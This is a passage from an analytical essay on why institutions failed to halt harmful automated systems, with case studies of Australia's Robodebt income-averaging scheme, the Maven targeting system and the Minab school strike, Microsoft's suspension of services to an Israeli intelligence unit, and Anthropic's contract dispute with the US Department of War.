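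But Congress was worried about espionage and propaganda, not about teenagers' mental health. TikTok's low standing made little difference when it came to the harm that both companies are accused of. Most states sued Meta in 2023, while Alabama did not sue TikTok until 2025. TikTok then obtained terms that Keller considers weaker than Meta's, and its personalized feed, like Meta's, is still the default.

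## Robodebt: an unlawful debt scheme run by an Australian department

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. A lawyer could say whether the department's method was legal, whereas researchers still disagree about whether Meta's feed harms teenagers. Government lawyers had raised doubts about its legality before the scheme began.

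A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. In the report's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal." She referred six people for further investigation, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared four of them in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

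### How averaging produced false debts

Australian law bases a person's benefit on their income in each fortnight, so that they get help when they earn little or nothing. The tax office had only the total each employer reported for a period of employment, which could be as vague as the whole financial year. The department's software divided each total evenly among the fortnights in that period. If the result was higher than the income the person had declared, the software treated the difference as a possible overpayment.

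Suppose a shop assistant earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefits with no earnings. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the software divides this evenly, counting A$1,000 as income in every fortnight. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table uses an invented benefit of A$600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 in that fortnight.

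| | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while working | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income per fortnight while on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight while on benefits | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit due over those 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$2,600 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$5,200 |

The department could then add a 10% penalty, which it called a recovery fee, bringing the bill to A$5,720. The assistant had declared every dollar correctly. Averaging works for someone who earns the same wage all year, but many people on benefits have casual or intermittent jobs.

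The department first wrote to people asking them to explain the difference online. If they confirmed the annual total, which was often correct, the department averaged their income without warning them. It did the same to people who never replied, some of whom had moved years earlier and never saw the letter. Only about 40% of people made contact during the 2015 pilots. By late January 2017, the online system had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

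Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details where necessary. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. If they failed, the department could deduct the money from their benefits, take their tax refunds or send debt collectors. Unlike the department, India's regulator had to show that it had a case before it took money from Jane Street, though it had not yet proved that case.

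### A fixed rule and a savings target

The department was the optimizer. Its software applied fixed rules, had no target and did not learn from the results. In its proposal, the department promised gross savings of A$1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, or about A$1,270 per review. This meant doing more than 14 times as many reviews per year as compliance officers had done by hand.

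To reach that figure, the department had to keep people out of the process. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that recipients would have to respond online. The government later extended the scheme to five more financial years. An averaged debt counted toward the target whether or not the person owed it, so the savings were a proxy for the overpayments the government was entitled to recover.

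The definition of a narrow optimizer doesn't require machine learning, and the department and its software together pursued one number while ignoring what that number didn't measure. But if Robodebt qualifies, so does almost any cost-cutting campaign that uses a computer. It can't show how a learning system finds harmful shortcuts that nobody intended, because people chose these shortcuts. The department also optimized poorly. Its online system worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff, and it became clear that the savings would never reach the forecast. Robodebt is more useful as evidence about stopping a narrow optimizer, because two inquiries have examined who knew what and when.

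### How a legal warning disappeared

Human Services paid benefits, but a separate Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. In late 2014, its lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, also worried that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. A director, Jason Ryman, shared her concern but felt he had no time to act on it.

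In February 2015 Human Services told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, agreed that the two departments should work on it. But by March 3 the proposal for cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income.

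The National Anti-Corruption Commission attributed much of this change to Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services. On February 27 he told Social Services officials that the revised scheme would not use averaging, which he knew was untrue, and he rewrote the proposal to match. The commission judged this to be serious corrupt conduct. It thought the demands of his superior, Malisa Golightly, had probably worn him down until he gave up insisting on integrity "in favour of a quieter life."

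A cabinet committee approved the scheme on March 25. It was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio alone, and ministers relied mostly on finance department summaries. The anti-corruption inquiry found that ministers "trusted implicitly in the integrity of the Cabinet process." This is clear evidence that institutional trust helped shield the scheme from scrutiny, although ministers also had too little time to check every proposal.

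Holmes thought Morrison should have asked why the need for legislation had disappeared. The anti-corruption inquiry cleared him, reasoning that he was entitled to rely on the departments' signed assurances and that officials would probably have reassured him if he had asked. Morrison welcomed the result in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026).

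### The warnings after the launch

The full online system opened in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. Officials received repeated warnings over the next three years.

| Date | Warning | Who had it | What they could do | Why the scheme continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2016 | Tribunal decisions rejecting averaged debts | Human Services | Appeal, or change the method | It obeyed each decision but kept averaging other people's income |
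| December 2016 and January 2017 | Press reports and a letter from a national welfare council | Ministers and Human Services | Suspend or end the scheme | They defended it, and the department fixed only the rollout |
| Early 2017 | The 2014 legal advice | The Commonwealth Ombudsman | Investigate and make recommendations | Social Services explained the advice away |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice that averaging was not permissible | Social Services | Seek a final opinion, or press for a halt | It left the advice in draft |
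| March 2019 | Advice from government solicitors that averaging had no basis in statute | Human Services | Concede the point in court | It tried to end the case without a ruling |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General's opinion | The government | End averaging | It ended averaging in November |

By January 2017 the press had published many stories about false debts, including one about a young man's suicide. Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Human Services paused the online system that month to deal with problems in its rollout, and restarted it after the Ombudsman reported in April. The department therefore had the means and the authority to stop the system.

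### What the Ombudsman accepted

The Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, began looking into Robodebt in January 2017 and asked Social Services for its legal advice. The department first supplied a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that averaging was allowed "as a last resort." The opinion cited no statute or court decision in support, and the Royal Commission found that the lawyer had written it under pressure.

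When the Ombudsman's office asked for earlier advice, Social Services handed over the 2014 warning. The department said Human Services had since changed the scheme to let people correct the figures, but the plan had included that opportunity from the start. The anti-corruption inquiry found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. This was the inquiry's only other finding of corrupt conduct.

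Deception only partly explains the outcome, because the Ombudsman's office by then had two conflicting opinions. Its staff doubted the department's legal advice, according to Royal Commission findings quoted in The Canberra Times, and it could have commissioned an outside opinion but did not. A draft of its report raised the question of whether the scheme was legal, but the published version left this out. The report concluded that the rules reflected the law and that the scheme's debts were accurate on the information available.

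Ministers then cited the report against journalists, academics, opposition politicians and a critical Senate committee. The inquiry might have stopped the scheme but had instead given it an official endorsement. The office raised the scheme's legality again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded it to leave the matter out of a follow-up report in 2019.

The overseer accepted the department's word on a question it could have checked, even though its own staff had doubts. This is closer to deference than anything at Knight Capital or Meta. The overseer presumed good faith, much as Meyer and Rowan describe, but officials who were deliberately misleading it also exploited that presumption.

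### Losing without appealing

People could challenge their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech by the tribunal's president (Kyrou, 2024), reports that first-level members questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted averaging in the circumstances in about 114 others. Holmes found that the decisions accepting averaging had not considered the relevant law, The Canberra Times reported. Some of the 431 decisions must have come too late to stop the scheme, but the first came in 2016.

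In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. He had invited Human Services to the hearing and asked it to address specific legal questions. The department sent written arguments that did not say whether averaging was lawful. It decided it had no grounds for an appeal, but it kept using the method and did not tell the tribunal about Carney's decision in later cases.

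First-level hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish its decisions, so recipients couldn't cite one another's victories. An appeal to the second level would have required both sides to argue the case and usually led to a published decision. The department lost only one debt when it lost at the first level, but losing an appeal could discredit the whole scheme. A May 2018 recommendation advised against challenging a decision because this would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and risk undermining the scheme.

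Shorten, a Labor minister and opponent of the scheme, said the government could have appealed the tribunal decisions or changed its policy but chose to pretend "the decisions weren't happening." The law required the head of Social Services to take account of relevant tribunal decisions, but nobody passed them on. *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, in The New Daily (2023), reported that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, admitted she had never read a 2017 tribunal ruling that the debts were unenforceable.

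Robodebt is a clear example of decoupling. Recipients could challenge their debts, and the department obeyed the decisions they won, but those decisions did not change its everyday work. The case is weaker evidence that legitimacy protected the scheme. The tribunal could cancel a debt but couldn't halt the method, and by never appealing, the department kept the question from reaching anyone with more authority.

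### The cases that ended averaging

In 2019 two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took their cases to the Federal Court. Government solicitors told Human Services in March that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt. The department set out to recalculate it as zero, hoping that this would end the case. At the solicitors' suggestion, it also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers.

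He advised in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without evidence that the person's earnings had been steady. On November 19 the minister for government services, Stuart Robert, announced that the department would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. Later that month the government settled Amato's case, and the court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

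The Solicitor-General's reasoning was close to the advice Social Services had received from its own lawyers in 2014. The government acted on the Solicitor-General's opinion within about two months, partly because it came from a more senior lawyer and partly because Amato's case was pending. In Perez's terms, the Solicitor-General had the standing that the departmental lawyers and tribunal members lacked.

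Robert later said he had worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme. But Renee Leon, then head of Human Services, testified that he had at first dismissed her calls to end it, according to the Goulburn Post. The Royal Commission also found that he had publicly defended the debts' accuracy with statistics he knew could not be right.

### Concealment and habit

Officials twice hid the legal problem when outsiders might have acted on it, first before the cabinet decision in 2015 and again during the Ombudsman's investigation in 2017. The recommendation not to appeal had a similar purpose. Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" aimed at concealing the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

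Habit also contributed. Human Services had long used averaging in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. Witnesses told the anti-corruption inquiry that officers also used it as a last resort when they could not find better evidence. Under Robodebt, averaging was still called a last resort, but the department no longer looked for better evidence first. Ryman and another official, Scott Britton, believed that the old and new practices were the same in principle, and both inquiries accepted that their belief was honest.

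This resembles the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA, except that the largest deviation came in a single redesign. The gradual part came later. Each time the department obeyed a tribunal decision in the individual case but ignored it in the rest of the scheme, the next decision became easier to ignore.

The inquiries disagree about how many people knew. Holmes thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the proposal no longer needed new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that two officials at Social Services had come to believe this by late March 2015. Its witnesses testified a decade after the events, when Holmes had already published her criticisms, and it rejected part of Withnell's testimony as a deliberate lie. But because it was deciding whether individuals had been corrupt, it had to separate dishonesty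 from incompetence more carefully than a general inquiry would.

In his 2021 judgment on the Robodebt class action, Justice Bernard Murphy wrote that, when choosing between a stuff-up and a conspiracy, "one should usually choose a stuff up." The Royal Commission, which reported two years later, quoted him. Evidence that emerged after his judgment supports that explanation for the actions of many of the staff, but not for those of Withnell or Wilson.

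### Whether the department's standing protected it

If people refused to pay debts calculated this way, a private company would normally have had to prove the debts in court, whereas Human Services could deduct the money from their benefits. That advantage came from the law, and it would have existed even if nobody had respected the department. So the burden Robodebt placed on recipients is not, by itself, evidence that legitimacy protected the scheme.

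The people best able to end Robodebt also wanted the savings, so deference isn't needed to explain their refusal, just as it isn't for Meta's executives. Legitimacy is more useful for explaining why outsiders didn't force them to stop. Cabinet ministers trusted the departments in 2015, and the Ombudsman gave Social Services the benefit of the doubt in 2017. The Ombudsman's endorsement then made it harder for critics to be heard.

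The complainants' low standing may have helped the scheme continue as much as the department's high standing did. Before the scheme began, Morrison promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat," and the government later attacked its critics in the media. Holmes found that welfare fraud was minuscule and blamed politicians of both main parties for suggesting otherwise. The department never used averaging on people with more influence, so nobody can say how quickly they would have stopped it.

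### Compensation and new rules

In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was certain to lose a central part of the class action. The government then agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel A$1.751 billion in debts. It settled the class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start, and people received about A$112 million more in 2022.

After the Royal Commission's report, the claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement and won a larger one. The Federal Court approved it on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) reported that about 125,000 registered claimants would share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. The settlement is worth A$548.5 million in all. The newspaper put the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The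 government had expected the entire package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion. Payments should begin before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result of the anti-corruption inquiry, because their key admissions to it cannot be used against them in a criminal trial. The commission had declined to investigate in 2024, and reconsidered only after its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest.

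The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a clear way for people to seek review of them, and public access to the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could check them. It also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems. Services Australia reported that the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. In her March 2026 statement *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions.

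By February 2026 the government had implemented two other recommendations: that cabinet proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and that departments help with the Ombudsman's investigations.

A 2024 law also replaced the old tribunal with a new one. As Kyrou described the bill, the new tribunal must publish decisions that reach significant legal conclusions. It can compel a department to attend a hearing, and it can send important cases to a senior panel whose decisions most other members must consider in similar cases. He thought these powers would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017, though he acknowledged the department could still have avoided a ruling from the panel. But the department would have found it harder to ignore Carney's decision, because other recipients could have read it and used it in their own cases.

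## The Maven targeting system and the strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Other counts range from 156 to at least 175. The US military was planning its strikes with the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. American databases still listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. As in Robodebt, officials relied on an incorrect record, but nobody in the school had a chance to dispute it.

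The military kept using Maven but changed it, and gave AI a larger part in checking intelligence. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the strike by late October 2026, so most of what the public knows about the causes comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage automatically. The data company Palantir built the present system. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) describes how it analyzes satellite, drone and radar data along with intelligence reports to find possible targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used it in Iran to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons for them. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of the system and, according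 to The Decoder, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Maven's users have to produce targets that a commander can approve, and people who describe its benefits mostly talk about the time it saves. Officers can plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days by clicking and dragging in a single program, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found that an Army corps using an earlier version of Maven could do with about 20 people what had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

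*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's rate was one target every 86 seconds. Officers could have spent longer than that on each target, because many were working at once and planners had probably prepared some targets long before.

Accuracy figures are scarcer and older. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, showing that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The system has changed considerably since then. The figures also measure whether software can recognize an object in an image, such as a truck, whereas in Minab the military located the intended building but was wrong about what it was used for.

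### Whether Maven is a narrow optimizer

Maven by itself does not fit the definition well, because it does several jobs and nobody has published a single score that the whole system maximizes. The goal seems to come from the people using it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that militaries deploy these systems mainly for efficiency, "generating as many potential high-value military targets for strikes as possible." He thought leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Almost nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded.

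If Feldstein is right, the number of targets had become a proxy for progress in the war. A strike on a school that used to be part of a barracks adds as much to that number as a strike on a barracks.

The optimizer would then be the military and its software together, just as in Robodebt it was a government department and its software. The evidence is thinner here, though, because Australia's Department of Human Services had written down a savings target, whereas no published document shows that American officers had a quota of targets or that their superiors judged them by the count. Armies also have good reasons to hurry. A slow targeting process could miss a mobile missile launcher, which may move within an hour. But that reason doesn't apply to the school, which had been in the same place for years.

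Maven is better described as a tool in an organization that prized speed. The case still bears on the legitimacy claim because it raises the question of why people let the process continue even though they knew it had killed more than a hundred children.

### How the school came to be a target

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports what officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg for an investigation published in September. Satellite images taken years before the strike showed new walls between the school and the compound, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. Some intelligence analysts noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the military's main targeting database.

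According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times described the same failure more specifically. The military had the correct information in a note an analyst had made about the site years earlier, but the people choosing targets missed it because the systems holding the information were not connected.

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts for staff to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said that senior officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency," and that this contributed directly to the strike.

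According to Semafor, reviewers working from outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones, and military experts said it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison. CNN's sources imply that the age of the information was itself a reason for doubt. The two accounts could both be true if the alerts appeared on many old entries. An alert on every old entry wouldn't show which one was wrong, and staff who see hundreds of alerts may stop reading them, much as Knight Capital's staff overlooked 97 emails. But commanders could have taken the alerts as a reason to recheck the whole list before starting the war.

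The evidence that staff cuts contributed to the strike is weaker. In 2025 the Pentagon moved to close its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office set up two years earlier to help commanders avoid killing civilians. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, reports that officials cited by Bloomberg counted staffing cuts among the causes. A larger staff would plausibly have checked more sites, but no public evidence shows that it would have checked the school.

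Maven's role is also disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the military did not necessarily use Maven's Claude-powered functions for this attack. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently played no decisive role. These doubts are about Claude, so they don't contradict Bloomberg's report about Maven as a whole.

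The meaning of "recommended" is also unclear. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* mentions reports that the school was already on a US target list. If so, Maven may only have ranked an entry that people had written years before. Picking out a school from fresh data would have been a much worse mistake than passing along an old label.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led US forces in the Middle East, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision on the Minab strike, but he did not claim to have seen the inquiry. Pentagon officials say that Maven never selects targets independently and that commanders decide on every strike. The Pentagon has not said who approved this one or what that person saw.

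Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the UN mission found the US had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, but accounts of the Pentagon inquiry describe an old database entry. If there was a report about a commander, someone had recent intelligence about the site and still failed to notice the school, so the outdated database entry would be a less complete explanation.

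### What the inquiries have established

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early March | Two initial damage assessments support reports of a US strike |
| March | An independent inquiry begins, under a general from outside Central Command, which runs the war |
| April | The inquiry's findings go to Central Command |
| May 19 | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, testifies that the incident "correlated" with a US attack |
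| Early July | Commanders have still not ordered the usual full review by the Defense Intelligence Agency |
| September 17 | The UN mission publishes its report |
| Late September | Bloomberg describes the unpublished Pentagon findings and the changes to Maven |
| October 23 | The Pentagon inquiry remains unpublished |

According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the nearby compound. The mission found no sign that anyone was using the school for military purposes. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission considered this more than negligence because the US knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and attacked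 anyway.

This last conclusion depends on what American officers knew, and the mission had no access to them. It wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) finds the mission's reasoning unconvincing, even though it has no doubt that the US committed war crimes in Iran. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), the lawyer Gabor Rona says the mission could have argued its case better. The Asser Institute's analysis goes further than the mission did, arguing that the failure to take precautions was so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff had at least consciously accepted the risk.

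CNN's report about the alerts could settle much of this argument. An officer who dismisses a warning that information is years out of date knows he is taking a risk, while one who never saw the warning may have been merely careless. The Pentagon's investigators interviewed the people involved, so their report probably shows whether the warnings were dismissed or never seen.

### Repair without a pause

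Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more public information, which would include a school's website or a map showing its name. It has also tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a commander approves a strike.

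There is a good case that this was the right response. If the main fault was a wrong entry in a database, officers using paper maps and telephones would have taken longer but still bombed the school. Switching Maven off would have left the entry in place and removed a tool for finding others like it. Software can compare thousands of sites with recent images, a tedious task that people do badly when tired. Connecting the analysts' notes to the targeting system would also address the specific failure that investigators reportedly found.

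This argument justifies the repair but not what the military did in the meantime. The military kept striking several hundred targets a day in the first month, when few if any of the changes can have been in place. If one target in a thousand was based on an entry as wrong as Minab's, that month's 13,000 targets included 13 such errors. Nobody outside the military knows the real proportion. The military could hardly have known it on March 1 either, which was a reason to find out before continuing.

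Without switching Maven off, commanders could have suspended strikes on buildings whose database entries were more than a year or two old until somebody had looked at recent images. They could still have attacked missile launchers and other moving targets. No published account reports that anyone in command proposed this or any other pause. In March, within weeks of the strike, the Pentagon instead made Maven a "program of record," a status that gives a military system long-term funding. Hudson argues that no rule required the Pentagon to pause the system, have it independently audited or publicly account for it after such a strike.

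No proposal for a pause has been reported, though officers may have argued for one in classified meetings. But officials decided on long-term funding before the independent investigator had delivered his findings, so whatever they discussed, they did not treat the inquiry as something that might change their minds about Maven.

Even after the repair, Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a person has to act on whatever it flags. The alerts that CNN described already flagged old intelligence, and officials reportedly ignored them to save time. More and better warnings will help only if commanders are willing to slow down for them. The organizations that fixed the system also built and used it, and some defense officials still worry that outdated intelligence could cause another such strike.

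### Secrecy, military necessity and human approval

Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war, spent months searching public sources to document the names and ages of the people killed in Minab. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the Associated Press used that work in its investigation. Outsiders have learned who died and what kind of missile killed them. But they can't see the database entry, the alerts or the approval, and anyone arguing to halt Maven would need all of these.

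Secrecy also kept information from people inside the military. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites CNN's sources as saying that Central Command "locked down" what witnesses told the inquiry and gave only a few officers access. Commanders who were still launching strikes could have used that information. In Perez's terms, they had the means and authority to stop, but Central Command was withholding what might have been the trigger.

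CNN's sources gave two reasons for the missing Defense Intelligence Agency review. One said it could not run at the same time as the independent inquiry. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when the agency's assessment of an earlier attack on Iran undercut President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" its nuclear program. The Pentagon later fired the agency's director. Both reasons may be true, and the agency's analysts have probably concluded that reporting unwelcome findings is risky.

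The military necessity argument against suspending Maven is that a pause in wartime can also kill people. If Maven finds launchers before they fire, suspending it puts soldiers and civilians at risk. This argument is serious, and it reflects a form of dependence, since the military had organized its campaign around the system's pace. It is least persuasive for February 28, the first day of the war. The US and Israel chose that date, so they were largely responsible for any lack of time to check fixed targets.

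Human approval is a subtler barrier to stopping Maven. Officials can answer criticism of the system by saying that a person decides on every strike, and that person's defenders can say he relied on the information in front of him. Both answers may be accurate, but together they leave nobody with an obvious reason to intervene.

How well human approval guards against errors depends on what the reviewer can see. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer who checks each one against fresh evidence and catches nine errors in ten leaves one wrong target on the list. If he instead checks them against the database that caused the errors, he leaves all ten, however conscientious he is, and his approval makes the list look safer. Semafor's account of reviewers with outdated information is close to this second situation. If CNN's sources are right about the alerts, the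 software supplied a reason for doubt and the humans overrode it, which is the opposite of the usual fear about AI in war.

The critics' standing also mattered, as US officials dismissed the evidence because of who had presented it, the reverse of deference. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, said the UN Human Rights Council had been "spouting unserious nonsense for decades," and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility because the US had withdrawn from the council. Neither response, as the Associated Press quoted them, addressed the playground or the walls.

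Outsiders' lack of legal power explains why they did not stop Maven better than the US military's legitimacy does. The UN mission accused the military of a war crime within seven months, but its report is not legally binding, and it had no power to halt a targeting system or suspend its use during the investigation. Legitimacy may have more to do with the military's right to keep its own inquiry secret, which few people would grant to a private company whose product had killed 123 children.

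### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

A supplier can stop providing a service without a court order, and it may know more than the public about what its customer is doing. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract. But Palantir took over much of the work, and the project grew into the system that the military used in Iran.

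Microsoft went further in September 2025 by withdrawing services that a military customer was already using. In August, The Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing millions of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud computers in Europe. Intelligence sources said that officers had used the recordings to help prepare airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft, whose terms of service forbid the mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

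This stop took about seven weeks from the newspaper report, much less time than any regulator needed with Jane Street or Meta. But Microsoft had not found the problem on its own. In May 2025, after employee protests, it said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft does not normally look at what customers store, and even its second review relied on its own business records, such as how much storage the unit was using, rather than the recordings.

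The Guardian reported that the archive had been operating since 2022. For about three years, then, Microsoft saw a paying customer using a lot of storage, which looks like good business. This is a commercial form of the permission route. A customer without institutional standing might have drawn as little scrutiny, since cloud companies have millions of customers and promise them all privacy.

The withdrawal may not have ended the surveillance either. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's European data center within days of the August article and, according to sources, planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. When a supplier withdraws but a competitor sells the same service, the customer loses some time and money and carries on.

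### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, reached a crisis the day before the Minab strike. The company had a contract worth up to $200 million, and the military was using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, arguing that the law already set the limits and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use what they have bought.

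Anthropic refused to drop the two exceptions by the deadline of February 27, 2026. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage American systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night. Claude was still part of Maven when the war began the next morning.

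Anthropic's terms allowed a system that proposes targets for a commander to approve, so the company was not trying to stop Maven. Its limit depended on a human making the decision, as did the Pentagon's defense. If Anthropic had won every point in the negotiation, the military could still have used Claude on February 28 exactly as it did. The dispute is evidence about how much power a supplier has, but it is little evidence about whether a supplier would have prevented the strike.

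The case suggests that suppliers have little power to stop a military from using their systems. An Anthropic executive told a court that once the military was running Claude on its own networks, the company could neither alter the model nor switch it off. Anthropic could still decline to sell new versions. By contrast, Microsoft had the means to stop Unit 8200 from using its services because the unit's data was stored on Microsoft's computers.

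Anthropic sued in two courts in March, with different results. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and one version of the supply chain label, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticizing it in public. On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version, which Hegseth had issued under a different law. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm, but gave more weight to the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Together, the rulings left Anthropic shut out of the department's contracts but allowed other agencies to use Claude. The appeals court scheduled a fuller hearing for May, and later rulings may have replaced both of these.

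The appeals court's reasoning also rests on military necessity, this time applied to a supplier. It makes objecting riskier at the very time a supplier is most likely to have reason to object. Microsoft risked less because its customer, a foreign military unit, could take its business elsewhere but could not bar Microsoft from selling to the US government. An American company that sees its software contributing to wrongful strikes by American forces now has to consider that it may lose far more than one contract if it protests, and that a rival may sign a contract the same day.

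## What the cases share, and whether legitimacy explains it

The case histories cover six established organizations. Four of their systems eventually stopped, the quickest within an hour of the market's opening and the slowest after about five years. The other two are still running.

| | Measure pursued | Harm | First warning | Time to a stop | Who acted | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
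| Knight Capital | Orders filled (a loose fit) | More than $460 million lost by the firm | Automated emails before the market opened | About 45 minutes of trading | Knight, perhaps with the exchange | Trigger and authority: no rule on when to disconnect |
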